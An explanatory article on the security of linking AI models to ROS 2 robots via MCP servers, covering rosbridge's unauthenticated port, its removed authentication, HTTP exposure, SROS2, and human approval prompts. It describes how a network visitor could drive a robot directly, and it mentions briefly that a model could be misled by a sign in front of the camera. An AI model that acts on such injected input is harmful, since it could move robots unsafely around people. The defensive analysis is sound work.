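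The developers' forum post, *ROS MCP Server Release!*, advertises that owners don't have to change the robot's code. They do have to run rosbridge on the robot. robotmcp's *Installation Guide* gives "Make the robot move forward" as an example request. With the default settings on a wheeled ROS 2 robot, it would typically travel like this:

| Hop | What happens | Identity check by default |
|---|---|---|
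| Person to AI application | The user types the request, and the model chooses a tool and a speed | Yes, an account login |
| AI application to MCP server | The application sends the tool call over stdio to a program it started | No, but strangers cannot reach it over the network |
| MCP server to rosbridge | The server sends the command to port 9090 on the robot | No |
| Rosbridge to the base driver | Rosbridge publishes the speed on `/cmd_vel` over DDS | No |
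| Base driver to motors | The driver sets the wheel speeds | No |

The account login protects only the first hop. A visitor on the same network can skip the AI application, connect to port 9090 and publish a speed directly. Turning on SROS2 would not stop the visitor if rosbridge had valid credentials and permission to drive the robot. Installing rosbridge to support MCP can therefore make a robot easier to reach, even if nobody attacks the MCP server.

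Rosbridge's protections were optional in ROS 1, and its ROS 2 version has since lost one. The package's changelog shows that developers added authentication in April 2013 and removed it in August 2021 because it was "old and not commonly used". Authentication also relied on another package that nobody maintained for ROS 2, which was holding up new releases. Encryption remains available but is off by default, according to ROS's package index.

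Owners can also open the MCP server to the network. robotmcp recommends HTTP for remote robots, teams and production use, but its guide has no step for adding a login. The guide's main HTTP example is safe at first because it listens only on the local machine, but a remote user would have to change that. In the Ubuntu package of *ROS MCP Server*, choosing HTTP starts the server automatically as a background service, so it can keep listening after the user closes the AI application.

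The project's main page lists permissions among the features wanted from contributors. The list may be out of date, since it also includes support for ROS actions, which the same page describes as working.

*Amazing ROS 2 MCP* avoids rosbridge by joining the ROS 2 network directly. This removes one open connection, but DDS still accepts every program unless the owner turns on SROS2. With SROS2, the owner could give this server its own enclave and forbid it to publish on selected topics. The server also has a test mode that sends no commands, a speed limit and a list of blocked topics. Those controls apply only to commands that pass through the server, so without SROS2 a visitor's laptop could still publish a speed above the limit.

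Other projects give the model a shorter list of actions. *AgentRob* (2026) describes an agent that uses MCP tools and drives Unitree robots over DDS. Its controller for the four-legged Go2 offers four actions, including a backflip. *Nav2 MCP Server* lets a model request a destination and leaves the driving to ROS 2's ordinary navigation software, which can plan around obstacles.

Approval prompts also work better for destinations than for speeds. A person can judge whether a robot should go to the loading bay, but cannot usefully approve ten speed commands a second. The person still has to know why the model chose that destination, since the model could have been misled by a sign in front of the camera. With *Nayantra*, which connects MCP to the Open-RMF fleet software, a single prompt can command a whole fleet, so one mistaken approval could send several robots to the wrong place.
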